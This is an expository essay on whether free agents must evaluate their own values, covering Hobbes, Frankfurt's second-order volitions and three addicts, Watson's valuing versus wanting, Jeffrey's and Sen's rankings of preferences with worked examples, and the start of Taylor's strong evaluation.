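# Evaluating One's Own Values as a Condition of Free Will and Moral Agency

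## What is missing in an agent that simply pursues what it values?

Many philosophers hold that an agent can pursue its goals with nothing in its way and still not be free. They think a free agent also evaluates the desires and values that move it, and has some idea of who it wants to be. Plato held an early, related view that freedom is self-mastery, with reason guiding the appetites. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Free Will* (2002), the modern versions begin with Harry Frankfurt in 1971 and Gary Watson in 1975. Both wanted to explain how someone can do exactly what she wants and yet not seem free. Frankfurt looked to people's desires about their own desires, and Watson looked to their judgments of what is good.

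### The classical view and the hand-washer

That puzzle does not arise in an older and simpler account. Thomas Hobbes, in the chapter of *Leviathan* (1651) that LibreTexts' *Compatibilism* reprints, defined liberty as the absence of external impediments to motion. A free man is one who is "not hindered to doe what he has a will to". The definition applies even to water, which has liberty when it runs down a channel but not while banks hold it in. Because only external impediments count, Hobbes thought that a man kept in bed by sickness lacks the power to get up, but not the liberty.

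Much of the appeal of this account was its compatibility with determinism, the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together allow only one future. In Hobbes's example, water runs downhill both freely and necessarily. Hume, in *Of Liberty and Necessity*, argued that the long dispute over the subject was mostly about words, since everyone already relies on a regular connection between motives and actions. He was as sure that an honest and wealthy friend would not stab him for his silver inkstand as he was that his house would not fall down. If freedom is the ability to act on one's wants, a person can be free even if those wants have causes. Compatibilism is the general name for the view that free will, or moral responsibility, can exist even if determinism is true. Moritz Schlick was still defending the classical form of it in 1930. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral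 Responsibility* quotes his examples of unfreedom, which are a locked door, a chain and a gun.

A woman might wash her hands sixty times a day even though she knows they are clean and the skin over her knuckles has split. Nobody forces her to wash, and she is doing what she most strongly wants to do, so she is free by Hobbes's test. Nor does she lack power, as the sick man does, because she is able to wash. Hobbes seems to have accepted this result for compulsive acts in general, but most compatibilists today find it unacceptable.

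Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, showed that the problem extends beyond a single case. If a person does something intentionally, she was able to do it. If freedom is the ability to do what one wants, she was also free to do it. Every intentional action is then free, including those that people ordinarily explain by addiction, mania or phobia, and "free" adds nothing to "intentional".

Classical compatibilists did have something more to offer, an analysis of what it means to say that a person could have acted otherwise:

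> A person could have done otherwise if and only if, had she chosen to do otherwise, she would have done otherwise.

The hand-washer also passes this test, since she would have left the tap alone if she had chosen to. But her compulsion prevents her from making that choice, so it hardly helps that she would have acted on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* (2004) gives a case of the same kind. Danielle, who is psychologically incapable of wanting to touch a blond dog, picks up a black puppy instead of a blond one. She would have picked up the blond puppy if she had wanted to, but she could not have picked it up because she could not have wanted to.

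The analysis still fails if we revise the condition to what she would have chosen had she *desired* to choose otherwise. People often want to choose one way but choose another, even though both options are open to them, so they can have the ability to choose otherwise without meeting the new condition. Changing "desired" to "most strongly desired" requires the doubtful assumption that people always choose what they most strongly desire. Cases like Danielle's also remain a problem, because a person may be unable to have the desire that the condition mentions.

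Isaiah Berlin asked what reason anyone could give, if determinism is true, for holding ordinary people responsible and not kleptomaniacs. Watson answered that the line people normally draw between free and unfree actions has nothing to do with determinism, and this seems right. Suppose random events in the hand-washer's brain gave her a one-in-fifty chance of walking past the sink each time. She would wash slightly less often but would be no freer. Determinism therefore cannot be what separates her from her neighbours. Watson did not claim that this vindicates compatibilism, and it does not, because determinism may still threaten everybody's freedom for other reasons.

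A surgeon is a better comparison. He scrubs at length before every operation and may want to do so as strongly as the hand-washer does. But he would endorse that want if asked about it, while she regards hers as an affliction. *Liberty Worth the Name* (1998), a Stanford dissertation on Hobbes's view, distinguishes addiction and compulsion, which reduce freedom by influencing what people will, from chains, which reduce it by preventing people from carrying out what they will. The hand-washer's problem, then, is her relation to her own wants.

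John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza offer a rival diagnosis. They hold that an action is free when the process behind it is responsive to reasons, meaning roughly that the same process could have led the person to act differently if she had had good enough reason to. The surgeon would stop scrubbing if the fire alarm rang, and perhaps the hand-washer would not. On this account, the hand-washer's low opinion of her own desire is incidental. The example doesn't show which account is right, because she has both problems.

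### Desires, preferences and values

It may sound odd to say that the hand-washer does what she "most wants", since she would love to stop. Watson thought the phrase ambiguous, and distinguishing desires, preferences and values helps separate its meanings. A desire is a state that inclines an agent towards doing or having something, and its strength, on one simple measure, is its power to move the agent. A preference ranks one state of affairs above another. To value something is to think it good or worth pursuing. Watson's squash player, who is losing badly, wants to smash his racquet into his opponent's face even though he sees nothing good in doing so, not even a small good that other considerations outweigh.

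Decision theory, the formal study of rational choice, shows what an agent would be like if it had a ranking and nothing further. Each outcome $s$ gets a number $v(s)$ for its place in the ranking. The agent estimates how probable each outcome is given each action $a$, and takes the action with the highest expected value:

$$
EV(a) = \sum_{s} P(s \mid a)\, v(s)
$$

Such an agent can be extremely clever and spend its whole life improving its estimates of $P$. But the calculation takes the values $v$ as given, and would work equally well with any others. Watson associated this picture of practical reason with Hume, and contrasted it with Plato's, on which reason helps determine what is valuable. If the relief that follows a wash has a high enough value, the formula recommends washing. In this respect it treats the hand-washer and the surgeon alike. The difference is that the values that predict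 the hand-washer's behaviour are not the ones she would give if someone asked her what matters.

"Pursuing what it values" can therefore describe two different agents. One has a ranking that steers its choices but no opinion about that ranking. The other judges certain things worth pursuing, such as the honour of its family, because it grew up with that judgment, and has never asked whether the judgment is any good. The second agent has begun to evaluate, since it can tell a worthless desire from a worthwhile one, but it has not scrutinised its values in the same way. Philosophers who make evaluation a condition of freedom disagree about how many levels of scrutiny are required.

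### Freedom and two kinds of responsibility

They also disagree about what it is a condition of. Philosophers usually understand free will as a significant kind of control over one's actions that makes them up to the agent. Some define this control as the ability to do otherwise, some as being the source of what one does, and many as both. Autonomy is self-determination, which means acting from motives that count as one's own. A person is morally responsible for an action when her relation to it makes praise or blame appropriate. Merely having caused it is not enough, since a small child can cause a fire. Moral agents have whatever capacities make someone a candidate for such praise and blame at all. Most people think that normal adults have these capacities and that very young children and other animals do not.

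Many philosophers tie free will to responsibility, and a few define free will as the strongest kind of control that responsibility requires. Frankfurt separated the two. As the philosopher Greenspan points out, he held that responsibility depends on acting freely, in the sense of doing what one wants, and that a person can do this without having free will. On this view, a condition on free will might have no bearing on blame.

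There may also be two kinds of responsibility. In the 1996 paper *Two Faces of Responsibility*, Watson distinguished attributability from accountability. According to Levy's summary in *The Good, the Bad and the Blameworthy*, an action is attributable to someone if it expresses who she is and where she stands on questions of value, and she is accountable for it if others may fairly sanction her for it.

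A man who grew up among people who mistook cruelty for strength may humiliate waiters as an adult. His behaviour shows what he stands for, but it is less clear whether he deserves the full anger of others. Watson allowed that accountability blame should perhaps be milder when terrible circumstances made it overwhelmingly hard for a person to learn respect for the standards in question. Sanctions and demands raise an issue of fairness that merely judging someone's character does not.

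Evaluating one's values is fairly directly connected to attributability, since an action can hardly show which values a person endorses if she has never evaluated them. The connection to accountability is looser. Someone who breaks a promise out of laziness still seems open to complaint even if he has never thought about what sort of person he is, provided he could see that the promise gave him a reason and could act on it. So an argument that evaluation is necessary for attributability may not show that it is necessary for accountability.

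Some philosophers, including T. M. Scanlon and Angela Smith, reject this division. They think others may hold a person to account for any action that reflects her own judgments. If they are right, a condition on attributability settles both questions. The terms have also changed in meaning. *Two faces of responsibility for beliefs* observes that Watson used them for two kinds of responsibility, while later writers have often used them for two competing theories.

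### Four forms of the claim

The claim that free agents evaluate their values can mean at least four things. Evaluation may be necessary for freedom (nobody is free without it) or sufficient (anyone who has it is free). In either case, the condition may be having the capacity to evaluate or actually using it. The same four versions arise for attributability, accountability and moral agency.

| Form of the claim | What would refute it |
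|---|---|
| The capacity is necessary | A free agent who cannot evaluate its values |
| The exercise is necessary | A free agent who can evaluate its values and has not |
| The capacity is sufficient | An unfree agent who can evaluate its values |
| The exercise is sufficient | An unfree agent who has evaluated its values |

Some of these forms imply others. Anyone who evaluates their own values has the capacity to do so. So if exercising the capacity is necessary, having it is necessary too, and if having it is sufficient, so is exercising it. The strongest forms are that exercising the capacity is necessary and that having it is sufficient.

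The hand-washer is a counterexample to both sufficiency claims as they stand. She can evaluate her desire to wash, and has done so with great clarity, but she goes on washing. A defender has to add the condition that the person's actions follow her evaluation. Even then, an older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on free will raises the difficulty that a compulsive desire might shape a person's considered judgment of what is good. Suppose that after twenty years the woman comes to believe that cleanliness matters more than anything else. Her judgment and her behaviour now agree, but it is hard to believe that this alone has made her free.

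Her case is weaker evidence for the necessity claims than it first appears. It suggests that a person loses freedom when she acts against her own evaluation, but it does not follow that a person with no evaluation to act against is also unfree. A fisherman might love the sea and his family without ever having asked himself whether he should. He has no inner objection to what he does. A defender of the necessity claim will say that he does not endorse it either, and merely acts on his strongest desires. A critic will say that freedom requires only the absence of inner opposition. If the fisherman could ask the question, he is a problem only for the view that exercising the capacity for evaluation is necessary. To threaten the view that the capacity itself is necessary, he would have to be unable to ask it.

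How much he threatens the exercise version depends on when the evaluation has to take place. A woman who decided at twenty that she would not cheat people may hand back a lost wallet at fifty without thinking about it. If evaluation had to accompany each free act, returning the wallet would not be free, and neither would most of what people do in a day. The view is more believable if earlier reflection can count, but its defenders then need to explain how a decision made thirty years ago makes today's action hers.

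## What are desires about desires, and how could they make a will free?

Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) implies that the woman who hands back the wallet does not have to reflect again at fifty. She has to want her honesty to move her, but she can want that for thirty years without thinking about it. Frankfurt observed that some people who want to be kind act kindly without forethought or any effort at self-control, while others who want to be kind behave nastily with just as little thought.

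Frankfurt came to this by asking what a person is. P. F. Strawson had applied the word to any type of thing that has both states of consciousness and a body, which includes many animals. Frankfurt thought this wasted a useful word. He thought a definition of "person" should pick out what matters most to people about themselves, and he found one such feature in how a person's desires are organised. His idea allows that a member of another species could be a person and that a human being could fail to be one.

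### The physician who wants a craving

A first-order desire is a desire to do something or not to do it, such as a desire to smoke. A second-order desire is a desire to have, or not to have, a certain first-order desire. Frankfurt used "desire" so broadly that someone can want to smoke without feeling anything, without knowing that she wants to, and while wanting much more strongly to do something else. So if we learn that she wants to smoke, we learn very little about what she will do.

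Frankfurt uses "will" to mean the first-order desire that moves an agent "all the way to action", or would move her if she acted. This differs from the everyday sense, in which a strong-willed person sticks to a resolution. If a man firmly intends to get up at six and run, but stays in bed because his desire for warmth is more effective, his will in Frankfurt's sense is to stay in bed.

Wanting to have a desire is different from wanting to act on it. Frankfurt's example is a physician who treats drug addicts and thinks he could help them better if he knew what their craving was like. He wants to have a desire for the drug. Imitating the sensations would not be enough, because a genuine desire has to incline him to some extent towards taking the drug. But he doesn't want the desire to make him take it, and he might sensibly put the drug out of his reach before the craving starts. He does not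 yet have the first-order desire for the drug, so an injection today might satisfy none of his desires.

Suppose a man wants to concentrate on his work, and also wants this desire to be the one that moves him. Frankfurt calls the latter desire a second-order volition, a desire that a certain first-order desire be one's will. Unlike the physician, this man must already have the first-order desire, since he could hardly want it to move him if he didn't have it. (Frankfurt set aside one exception, a man who so admires a friend that he wants to be moved by whatever moves the friend, without knowing what that is.) If the man who wants to concentrate spends the morning reading about football, he still has that desire, but it is not his will, so his second-order volition is unsatisfied.

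### What a wanton lacks

Frankfurt reserved the word "person" for agents with second-order volitions, so the physician's sort of second-order desire is not enough to make an agent a person. He called an agent with desires but no second-order volitions a wanton. He admitted that the line was somewhat arbitrary, because a creature with second-order desires but no second-order volitions would still differ a good deal from an ordinary animal.

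Wantons include all non-human animals that have desires, all very young children and perhaps some adults. Adults who are persons can also act wantonly at times. A wanton can be intelligent and patient, working out elaborate plans and putting off one satisfaction for the sake of another. The clever maximiser of expected value, which has a ranking but no opinion about it, could be a wanton. But Frankfurt thought that persons need reason, since a creature without it could not become critically aware of its own will.

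Frankfurt explained that second-order volitions express evaluations only in the sense that they are preferences, and that people can form them capriciously and without any thought of morality. A man who decides on a whim that he wants envy to govern how he treats his brother has a second-order volition, so he is not a wanton. Watson and Charles Taylor both objected that evaluating a desire takes more than wanting to have it.

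The fisherman who loves the sea and has never asked himself whether he should could have a volition without having noticed it, because volitions need no deliberation. If he began to prefer the bar to the boat and the change troubled him, he presumably wanted his love of the sea to move him all along. If he followed the new desire as contentedly as the old one, he would look like a wanton. Reading volitions this way makes the theory much easier to believe about ordinary people, most of whom rarely examine their motives. It also makes wantons hard to identify, because an unnoticed volition may not show until something threatens it.

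The theory requires more than the capacity to evaluate one's desires, though. Frankfurt counted a person as a wanton whether he was unable to evaluate his desires or indifferent to doing so. The fisherman must therefore actually have a view about what moves him, even if he could not express it clearly.

### Being free to have the will one wants

Hobbes equated freedom with doing what one wants. Frankfurt agreed that this captures something about free action but denied that it captures free will. An animal may be free to run in any direction it likes, but nobody supposes that its will is free. A person can also lose freedom of action without her will becoming any less free. Suppose the lock on a woman's office door has jammed and she hasn't noticed. She is no longer free to leave, but she can make up her mind about leaving as freely as before.

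Frankfurt modeled freedom of the will on freedom of action. Freedom of action is, roughly, the freedom to do what one wants to do. Freedom of the will is the freedom to want what one wants to want or, more exactly, to have the will one wants. Frankfurt thought that someone with both has all the freedom anyone could desire or conceive of.

For Frankfurt, a person's will is free only if the desire that moves her is the one she wants to be moved by, and she could have made some other first-order desire her will instead. The first condition, a match between her will and her second-order volition, is not enough because the match may be a happy accident. Frankfurt said that a person who knows her own match is accidental feels the lack of freedom.

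Frankfurt held that a theory of free will should explain why anyone would want free will and why people do not think animals have it. He thought his own theory did both. People who have the will they want satisfy certain desires, while those who lack it feel like bystanders to the forces that move them. Animals without second-order volitions have no such desires to satisfy or frustrate.

Frankfurt used the same two requirements against Roderick Chisholm, who held that a free agent causes some events in her own brain without being caused to do so. Frankfurt replied that Chisholm had given no reason to think a rabbit moving its leg does this any less often than a man moving his hand. He also could not see why anyone should care about interrupting the order of natural causes, since a life with such interruptions might feel just like one without them. The first objection is less damaging than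 it sounds, because Chisholm could add a condition that rabbits fail. The second is harder to answer that way, but a person may reasonably care about being the source of her acts even if she could never feel the difference.

### Three addicts

In Frankfurt's best-known cases, one of the two conditions can hold without the other. The cases concern three men who have the same physiological addiction and cannot resist the craving.

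The unwilling addict hates his addiction. He wants the drug but also wants to refrain, and he has a second-order volition that the desire to refrain should determine what he does. He tries everything he can think of to resist, but the craving is always too strong. Both desires are literally his, but Frankfurt argued that by siding with one, the addict makes it more truly his own and withdraws from the other. Frankfurt called this identification. Because of it, the addict can meaningfully say that the force moving him to take the drug is not his own.

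The wanton addict may have the same two first-order desires, perhaps because past conditioning makes him averse to the drug he craves. He will be partly dissatisfied whichever desire wins, but he can't lose the struggle between them because he has no preference about which should win.

The willing addict is delighted with his addiction. If his craving began to fade, he would try to revive it. Although he has the will he wants, Frankfurt denied that it is free, because the craving would move him to take the drug whether he wanted it to or not.

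| Addict | Is his will free? | Does he take the drug of his own free will? | May he be responsible for taking it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unwilling | No. He wants a different desire to move him | No. He takes it against his will | No, since responsibility requires acting freely |
| Wanton | No. He has no view about what his will should be | Apparently not, since he has no will that he wants | Frankfurt gave no explicit verdict |
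| Willing | No. The craving would move him whatever he wanted | Yes | Yes |

None of the three has a free will, but one of them may still be responsible for what he does, since Frankfurt tied responsibility to acting of one's own free will rather than to having a free will. A person acts of her own free will if she does what she wants to do because she wants to do it, and the will that moves her is hers because it is the will she wants. It then doesn't matter whether she had alternatives, because she would not have taken them and can't complain that anyone forced her will on her.

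The wanton addict in the table is hard to classify. He does what he wants and nobody forces him, so he seems to act freely in the ordinary sense. But he does not fit the fuller description of someone who acts of her own free will, because he has no desire to have the will he has. Frankfurt offered that description as sufficient for responsibility but did not clearly say that it was necessary. If it is necessary, the wanton addict is not responsible for what he does, and critics who think an indifferent adult can be blamed for hurting people would object.

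Frankfurt described the willing addict's desire as overdetermined, meaning that it has two causes, each of which would have been enough. It moves him because he is addicted and also because he wants it to. The second cause is open to doubt. A passenger who is delighted with his bus's route is not driving the bus. A defender can reply that the willing addict would act to restore his craving if it weakened, like a passenger ready to seize the wheel at any wrong turn. But that passenger has not yet steered the bus. It is unclear whether approval plus readiness to act amounts to a cause of the addict's desire. If it does not, Frankfurt needs another reason for holding him responsible.

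### Why the theory is neutral about determinism

This account leaves open where second-order volitions come from. It concerns the relations among a person's desires when she acts, and those relations could hold whether earlier causes or chance produced them. Frankfurt found it conceivable that forces beyond anyone's control determine that some people have free wills and others do not, and he thought this seemed paradoxical only at first glance. He also allowed that people might acquire free will in some third way, if there is one.

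Frankfurt also allowed that if somebody deliberately turned the willing addict into an addict, both of them may be fully responsible for his taking the drug, although neither is solely responsible. He compared this to two people who flick separate switches at the same moment, when either switch would have turned on the light. Neither person has only half the responsibility. The comparison shows that full responsibility can be shared, but it assumes that taking the drug is the addict's own act, which someone worried about manipulation would dispute.

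The claim of neutrality is more convincing for acting of one's own free will than for having a free will. Acting of one's own free will requires no alternatives, so people could do it even if nobody ever had any. Having a free will requires that the agent could have made a different desire her will. Whether anyone in a deterministic world could have done so is the old question of whether people can do otherwise, applied to the will instead of to actions. Incompatibilists such as Peter van Inwagen argue that no one can change the laws of nature or the state of the world before her birth, and that if determinism is true, these together determine all her movements. The same reasoning would apply to which of her desires moves her.

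Frankfurt called the meaning of "could have done otherwise" a vexed question and did not try to settle it. He could say that a person's will is free if a different desire would have moved her had she wanted it to. But this repeats the classical compatibilist's conditional analysis and faces the same objection as in the case of Danielle and the blond puppy, since a person may be unable to want a different will. So his theory of free will needs an answer about determinism in a way that his theory of responsibility doesn't.

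People's desires about their desires can also conflict. A woman may want her ambition to motivate her and also want it not to. Frankfurt thought that if she can't resolve the conflict, she has no second-order volition and may end up watching her own behaviour like a bystander. She might form a third-order desire to break the tie, and in theory the series could continue without limit. Frankfurt held that a decisive commitment to one desire ends the series, but his critics did not accept this reply, and he later reworked it.

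### Ranking one's own rankings

The usual theory of rational choice gives an agent one ranking of outcomes, which left no obvious place for wanting to want something. In *Preference among Preferences*, Richard Jeffrey (1974) extended the theory so that an agent could also rank its own preferences.

The extension depends on what kind of thing an agent ranks, and Jeffrey's *Frameworks for Preference* (1974) contrasts two views. Leonard Savage had treated the things an agent chooses between as functions from states of nature to consequences, which separates her acts from nature. Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker treated them as propositions. On this view, the agent is part of nature, and her acts are among the facts that make up a possible state of the world. Her preferences are facts about the world too, so if she can rank the proposition that it rains tomorrow, she can also rank the proposition that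 she prefers abstaining to smoking.

Let $s$ now stand for smoking, $a$ for abstaining, and $\succ$ for "is preferred to". A smoker who wishes she had different preferences satisfies both of these:

$$
s \succ a \qquad\text{and}\qquad (a \succ s) \succ (s \succ a)
$$

There is no contradiction here, because one formula ranks two acts and the other ranks two conditions she might be in. To see that one coherent set of numbers can produce both, we need Jeffrey's measure of desirability. The desirability of a proposition $X$ is the average desirability of the detailed possibilities $w$ in which it might be true, weighted by how likely each is if $X$ is true:

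$$
\mathrm{des}(X) = \sum_{w} P(w \mid X)\,\mathrm{des}(w)
$$

The figures below are a constructed example and do not come from Jeffrey's paper. $P_s$ is the proposition that the woman prefers to smoke, and $P_a$ is the proposition that she prefers to abstain. She is 95 per cent sure that she prefers to smoke. She has a 90 per cent chance of smoking if she prefers to smoke, and an 80 per cent chance of abstaining if she prefers to abstain.

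| Possibility | Desirability | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers to smoke, and smokes | 3 | 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855 |
| Prefers to smoke, but abstains | 1 | 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.095 |
| Prefers to abstain, and abstains | 6 | 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.040 |
| Prefers to abstain, but smokes | 0 | 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.010 |

She would most like to be someone who abstains and prefers to. Given the preference she almost certainly has, though, a cigarette is better than going without. The scores for the two acts are:

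$$
\mathrm{des}(s) = \frac{0.855 \times 3 + 0.010 \times 0}{0.865} \approx 2.97
$$

$$
\mathrm{des}(a) = \frac{0.095 \times 1 + 0.040 \times 6}{0.135} \approx 2.48
$$

So she prefers to smoke. The scores for the two preferences come out the other way round:

$$
\mathrm{des}(P_s) = 0.9 \times 3 + 0.1 \times 1 = 2.8
$$

$$
\mathrm{des}(P_a) = 0.8 \times 6 + 0.2 \times 0 = 4.8
$$

The smoker wishes she preferred not to smoke. Her arithmetic is correct and her preferences are consistent, so she need not be confused.

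The example also depends on how well she knows herself. If she were only 90 per cent sure that she preferred smoking, abstaining would score about 3.35 and smoking about 2.93. She would then prefer to abstain while thinking it very likely that she preferred to smoke, because abstaining would be good news about what she is like. In the original figures, abstaining raises the probability that she prefers to abstain from 5 per cent to about 30 per cent, and the formula counts that in the act's favour even though the act may not change her preference. If she were completely certain that she preferred smoking, preferring to abstain would have probability zero and the formula would give it no score. This is awkward for modelling the unwilling addict, who presumably has no doubt about what he craves.

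*Second-Order Preferences and Instrumental Rationality* (2011) argues that a smoker who ranks her preferences this way need not put out the cigarette. On this view, preferences about preferences bear only on acts that change or maintain her preferences, and they do not override ordinary preferences when an act serves ordinary ends. Suppose that a treatment would certainly make her prefer to abstain and leave the other figures as they are. It would raise the average value of her prospects from 2.9 to 4.8, so she should accept any treatment whose drawbacks amount to less than 1.9. If no treatment is available, her second-order preferences give her no reason to put out a lit cigarette. This result is sensible if second-order preferences are just more preferences, but someone who thinks that they express what the smoker really stands for will find it too weak.

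Formal preferences about preferences do not exactly match Frankfurt's second-order desires. A preference settles what an agent would choose, but she may have a desire without choosing to act on it. The physician wants to feel the desire for the drug but does not want to prefer taking it. A recent economic model, presented in *A Representation of Preference over Preferences and the Act of Choosing*, defines preferring a preference as preferring to behave as if one held it. By that definition, the physician does not prefer to have an addict's preference, since he doesn't want to behave like an addict. The man who wants to concentrate on his work does prefer to have a hard worker's preference. The model's preferences about preferences are therefore closer to Frankfurt's second-order volitions than to second-order desires in general.

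### Sen's prisoners

Amartya Sen came to the idea of rankings of rankings by objecting to economists' use of a single ordering to represent a person's interests and welfare, her idea of what should be done and her actual choices. In a passage that *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006) reproduces, he remarked that someone with no use for distinctions among these "must be a bit of a fool". Sen (1977), in *Rational Fools*, was especially interested in commitment, where a person acts on a principle or loyalty even though doing so lowers her own welfare. A single ordering can't show this loss, because whatever she chooses automatically counts as what she prefers.

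His remedy was to rank whole orderings of outcomes, as he had already proposed in *Choice, Ordering and Morality* (1974). Four outcomes can be ordered in twenty-four ways, leaving ties aside. A person may think some of these orderings are better to have or to act on than others, and she need not compare them all.

Sen illustrated the idea with the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two prisoners each choose whether to cooperate with the other or defect, without knowing the other's choice. In the version in MacIntosh's *Co-operative Solutions to the Prisoner's Dilemma*, each gets 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one cooperates, he gets 1 and the defector gets 4. Each prisoner does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so two self-interested prisoners get 2 each when they could have had 3.

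Now suppose that they had different orderings. In the table, C is cooperating, D is defecting, and the prisoner's own choice comes first.

| Ordering | Outcomes from best to worst | What the prisoner does |
|---|---|---|
| Self-interested | DC, CC, DD, CD | Defects whatever he expects |
| Assurance | CC, DC, DD, CD | Cooperates if he expects the other to |
| Other-regarding | CC, CD, DC, DD | Cooperates whatever he expects |

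Sen suggested that a moral code could rank these orderings, with the other-regarding one at the top and the self-interested one at the bottom. The prisoners can keep their self-interested preferences. If both act *as if* they had other-regarding ones, each gets 3, which is better than 2 even by the self-interested measure. Two prisoners who act on assurance orderings do equally well if each trusts the other to cooperate.

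This gives the pair a reason to want different orderings, but it gives neither prisoner a self-interested reason to change alone. If one becomes other-regarding while his partner stays selfish, he gets 1 and his partner gets 4. Choosing between these two orderings is therefore another Prisoner's Dilemma with the same payoffs. The assurance ordering is safer if the prisoners can see each other's orderings, because a man who has it will defect against a selfish partner and get the 2 he would have got anyway. But if orderings are hidden, a prisoner can justify ranking the other-regarding one first only by morality or the good of both, not by his own advantage.

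Silva-Leander (2011), in *Revealed Meta-Preferences*, formalises part of Sen's critique of revealed preference theory, which infers people's preferences from their choices, and explores other versions of the theory's central axiom. Any such project faces a difficulty, because a choice shows which ordering the prisoner acted on but does not by itself show which one he would have liked to act on.

A ranking like Sen's is also not yet a second-order volition. A prisoner may sincerely rank the other-regarding ordering first on moral grounds and still want to be moved by self-interest. He has judged which ordering is morally best, which is different from wanting that ordering to guide his actions.

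### Which ranking belongs to the smoker?

Jeffrey's numbers have a related gap, because they don't show whether an agent cares what moves it. The scores of 2.97 for smoking and 4.8 for preferring to abstain come from the same four desirabilities and the same probabilities, and neither score has a higher status than the other. If an agent's ranking covers facts about its own preferences, its preferences among those facts follow by arithmetic, and a sufficiently clever wanton could do that calculation without caring what moves it.

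The numbers also don't show why a smoker would rather be someone who prefers to abstain. One smoker may loathe her craving and regard it as an intruder. Another may like her craving but want even more to earn the bonus her employer pays to staff who lose their taste for cigarettes. Both could have exactly the figures in the table, but only the first has withdrawn from her desire to smoke in the way that Frankfurt's unwilling addict withdraws from his craving.

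In some cases the lower ranking seems to be more truly the person's own. A woman whose parents taught her to despise pleasure may love to dance and wish that she didn't. Her preferences have the same structure as the smoker's. Many people would say that her love of dancing is her own and the wish to be rid of it is her parents', but no one could determine from a set of desirabilities whether that is right.

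## Is wanting to have a desire the same as judging it worth having?

A man who learned as a boy that divorce is always wrong may still shrink from it after he stops seeing any justification for staying married. He feels guilty, and perhaps he even calls divorce wicked, so his aversion looks like one of his values. Watson denied that it is one, because the man no longer judges that he ought to stay. The dancer's wish to be rid of her love of dancing may be a similar leftover. If she thinks, on calm reflection, that dancing is part of a good life, then the wish comes from her upbringing and conflicts with her values, so she can want to lose a desire without judging that she would be better off without it. If she still agrees with her parents, her love of dancing conflicts with her values instead.

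### What a person values and what moves her

People sometimes see no value at all in what they desire. Besides the squash player, Watson described a mother who has a sudden urge to drown her bawling child in the bath.

A person can also have a lasting desire and see no value in satisfying it. Watson imagined a man who thinks his sexual desires are the work of the devil, and compared him with a celibate who thinks that sex is good but that a life without it would suit him better. Only the celibate believes he is giving up something good.

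Watson accepted that every desire gives a person some reason to satisfy it, since frustration is unpleasant. But he pointed out that this is only a reason to be rid of the desire, and a tranquilliser or a cold shower would also remove it. By contrast, a woman who wants to finish writing a novel would not accept a pill that took away that desire.

Cases like the mother's are probably rare. More often, people see some value in what they desire, but desire it more strongly than they think it deserves. To cover both kinds of case, Watson distinguished two systems within a person:

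- Her valuational system is the set of considerations that, together with her factual beliefs, leads her to judge what is the thing to do, all things considered.
- Her motivational system is the set of considerations that move her to act.

On Watson's account, a person's values are the principles and ends that she would say, in a calm and honest moment, make up a good, fulfilling and defensible life. He admitted that few people have worked out anything so complete, but he thought everybody has some long-term aims and principles they are willing to defend.

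The two systems must overlap a good deal, because we would doubt that someone held a value if it never moved her. But they need not coincide, and Watson used the difference between them to explain unfreedom. The hand-washer judges that she should leave the tap alone, but her desire to wash persists whatever she judges, so her own will stops her from doing what she values. Watson could therefore keep the old idea that freedom is the ability to get what one wants, provided that "what one wants" means what one values.

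God, as traditionally conceived, has no such gap because only his judgment moves him, and animals have none because only appetite and perhaps passion move them. Watson thought that only a being that judges what is best to do can be a free agent, so he did not count animals as free. Human beings have both sources of motivation, and he thought they were only more or less free, "typically less".

However, a gap between what someone judges best and what she does is not enough to make her action unfree. Someone who takes a third slice of cake against her better judgment could perhaps have stopped. Watson said in a footnote that his distinction between wanting and valuing does not by itself separate weakness of will from compulsion.

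Watson thought that many of the things people value depend on their appetites, so reason and appetite need not be opposed. Most people would feel they had lost something if tasteless capsules replaced their meals and they never felt hungry again, because they value both eating and the hunger that makes it a pleasure. The difference between valuing and desiring lies in where a want comes from, so a list of the things someone wants will not show it. A man may want his dinner because he is hungry, because he enjoys eating or because he thinks he ought to keep his strength up.

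Watson required a cool moment because desires can distort judgment while they last. A man who has had two drinks may sincerely think a third is a good idea and regret it in the morning. His considered view is presumably the one he holds before and after. But coolness is not always a good guide. A woman might admit that she hates her job only when she is furious, and spend her calm hours talking herself out of it. Watson also required that the moment be free of self-deception, which helps with her case, but applying this condition requires knowing in which mood she is being honest with herself.

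Adrian Piper criticises the definition on different grounds, objecting in *The Problem of Rational Final Ends* that calling a person's ends "defensible" does not make them so. Someone whose favourite activity is howling at the moon could present it as part of a defensible life. This is a serious objection if Watson needed to show that a free agent's values are rationally justified. If Watson only needed to identify the agent's standpoint, it is enough that the howler would sincerely defend howling, and he could still be free even though his life would be strange.

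### Why the evaluation usually concerns actions

Frankfurt described an agent who has desires and then forms a view about which should move him. Watson thought this got the usual order wrong. In his view, people first ask which course of action is most worth taking, and they often settle on something they had no previous desire to do.

Suppose a woman who has never wanted to give blood reads that a hospital is short of it and decides that she should give some. She is not choosing among desires she already had. Her decision gives her a reason to want her new desire to prevail over her fear of needles, and that want is a second-order volition. She has it because she judged that giving blood was worth doing. Watson concluded that the judgment about the action comes first and that the desire about a desire follows from it. He also doubted that a desire could represent the agent's own point of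 view merely because it was of a higher order.

Watson claimed only that this is what generally happens. Some people, such as Frankfurt's physician, do start from a question about their own desires. He judges that a craving for a drug would be worth having, though he sees no value in taking it. A desire can therefore be worth having even if its object is worthless. The reverse is also possible, since a woman might think that winning a prize would be a fine thing but that wanting to win it would spoil her work.

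If Watson is right, free agents need less self-scrutiny than Frankfurt's account suggests. The fisherman who loves the sea may never have had an opinion about his own motives, but he very likely thinks that fishing is a good way to live and that his family is worth providing for. He can judge what to do by those values, and if he acts on those judgments, he meets Watson's condition. The 1975 paper gives no clear reason to think he must also evaluate the values themselves.

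### Taylor's strong evaluation

In *Responsibility for Self* (1976), which he later revised as *What is human agency?* (1985), Charles Taylor asked how far Frankfurt's second-order desires could explain what it is to be a responsible human agent. He agreed with Frankfurt that human beings are distinctive because they can evaluate their desires, but he thought there were two very different ways of doing so.

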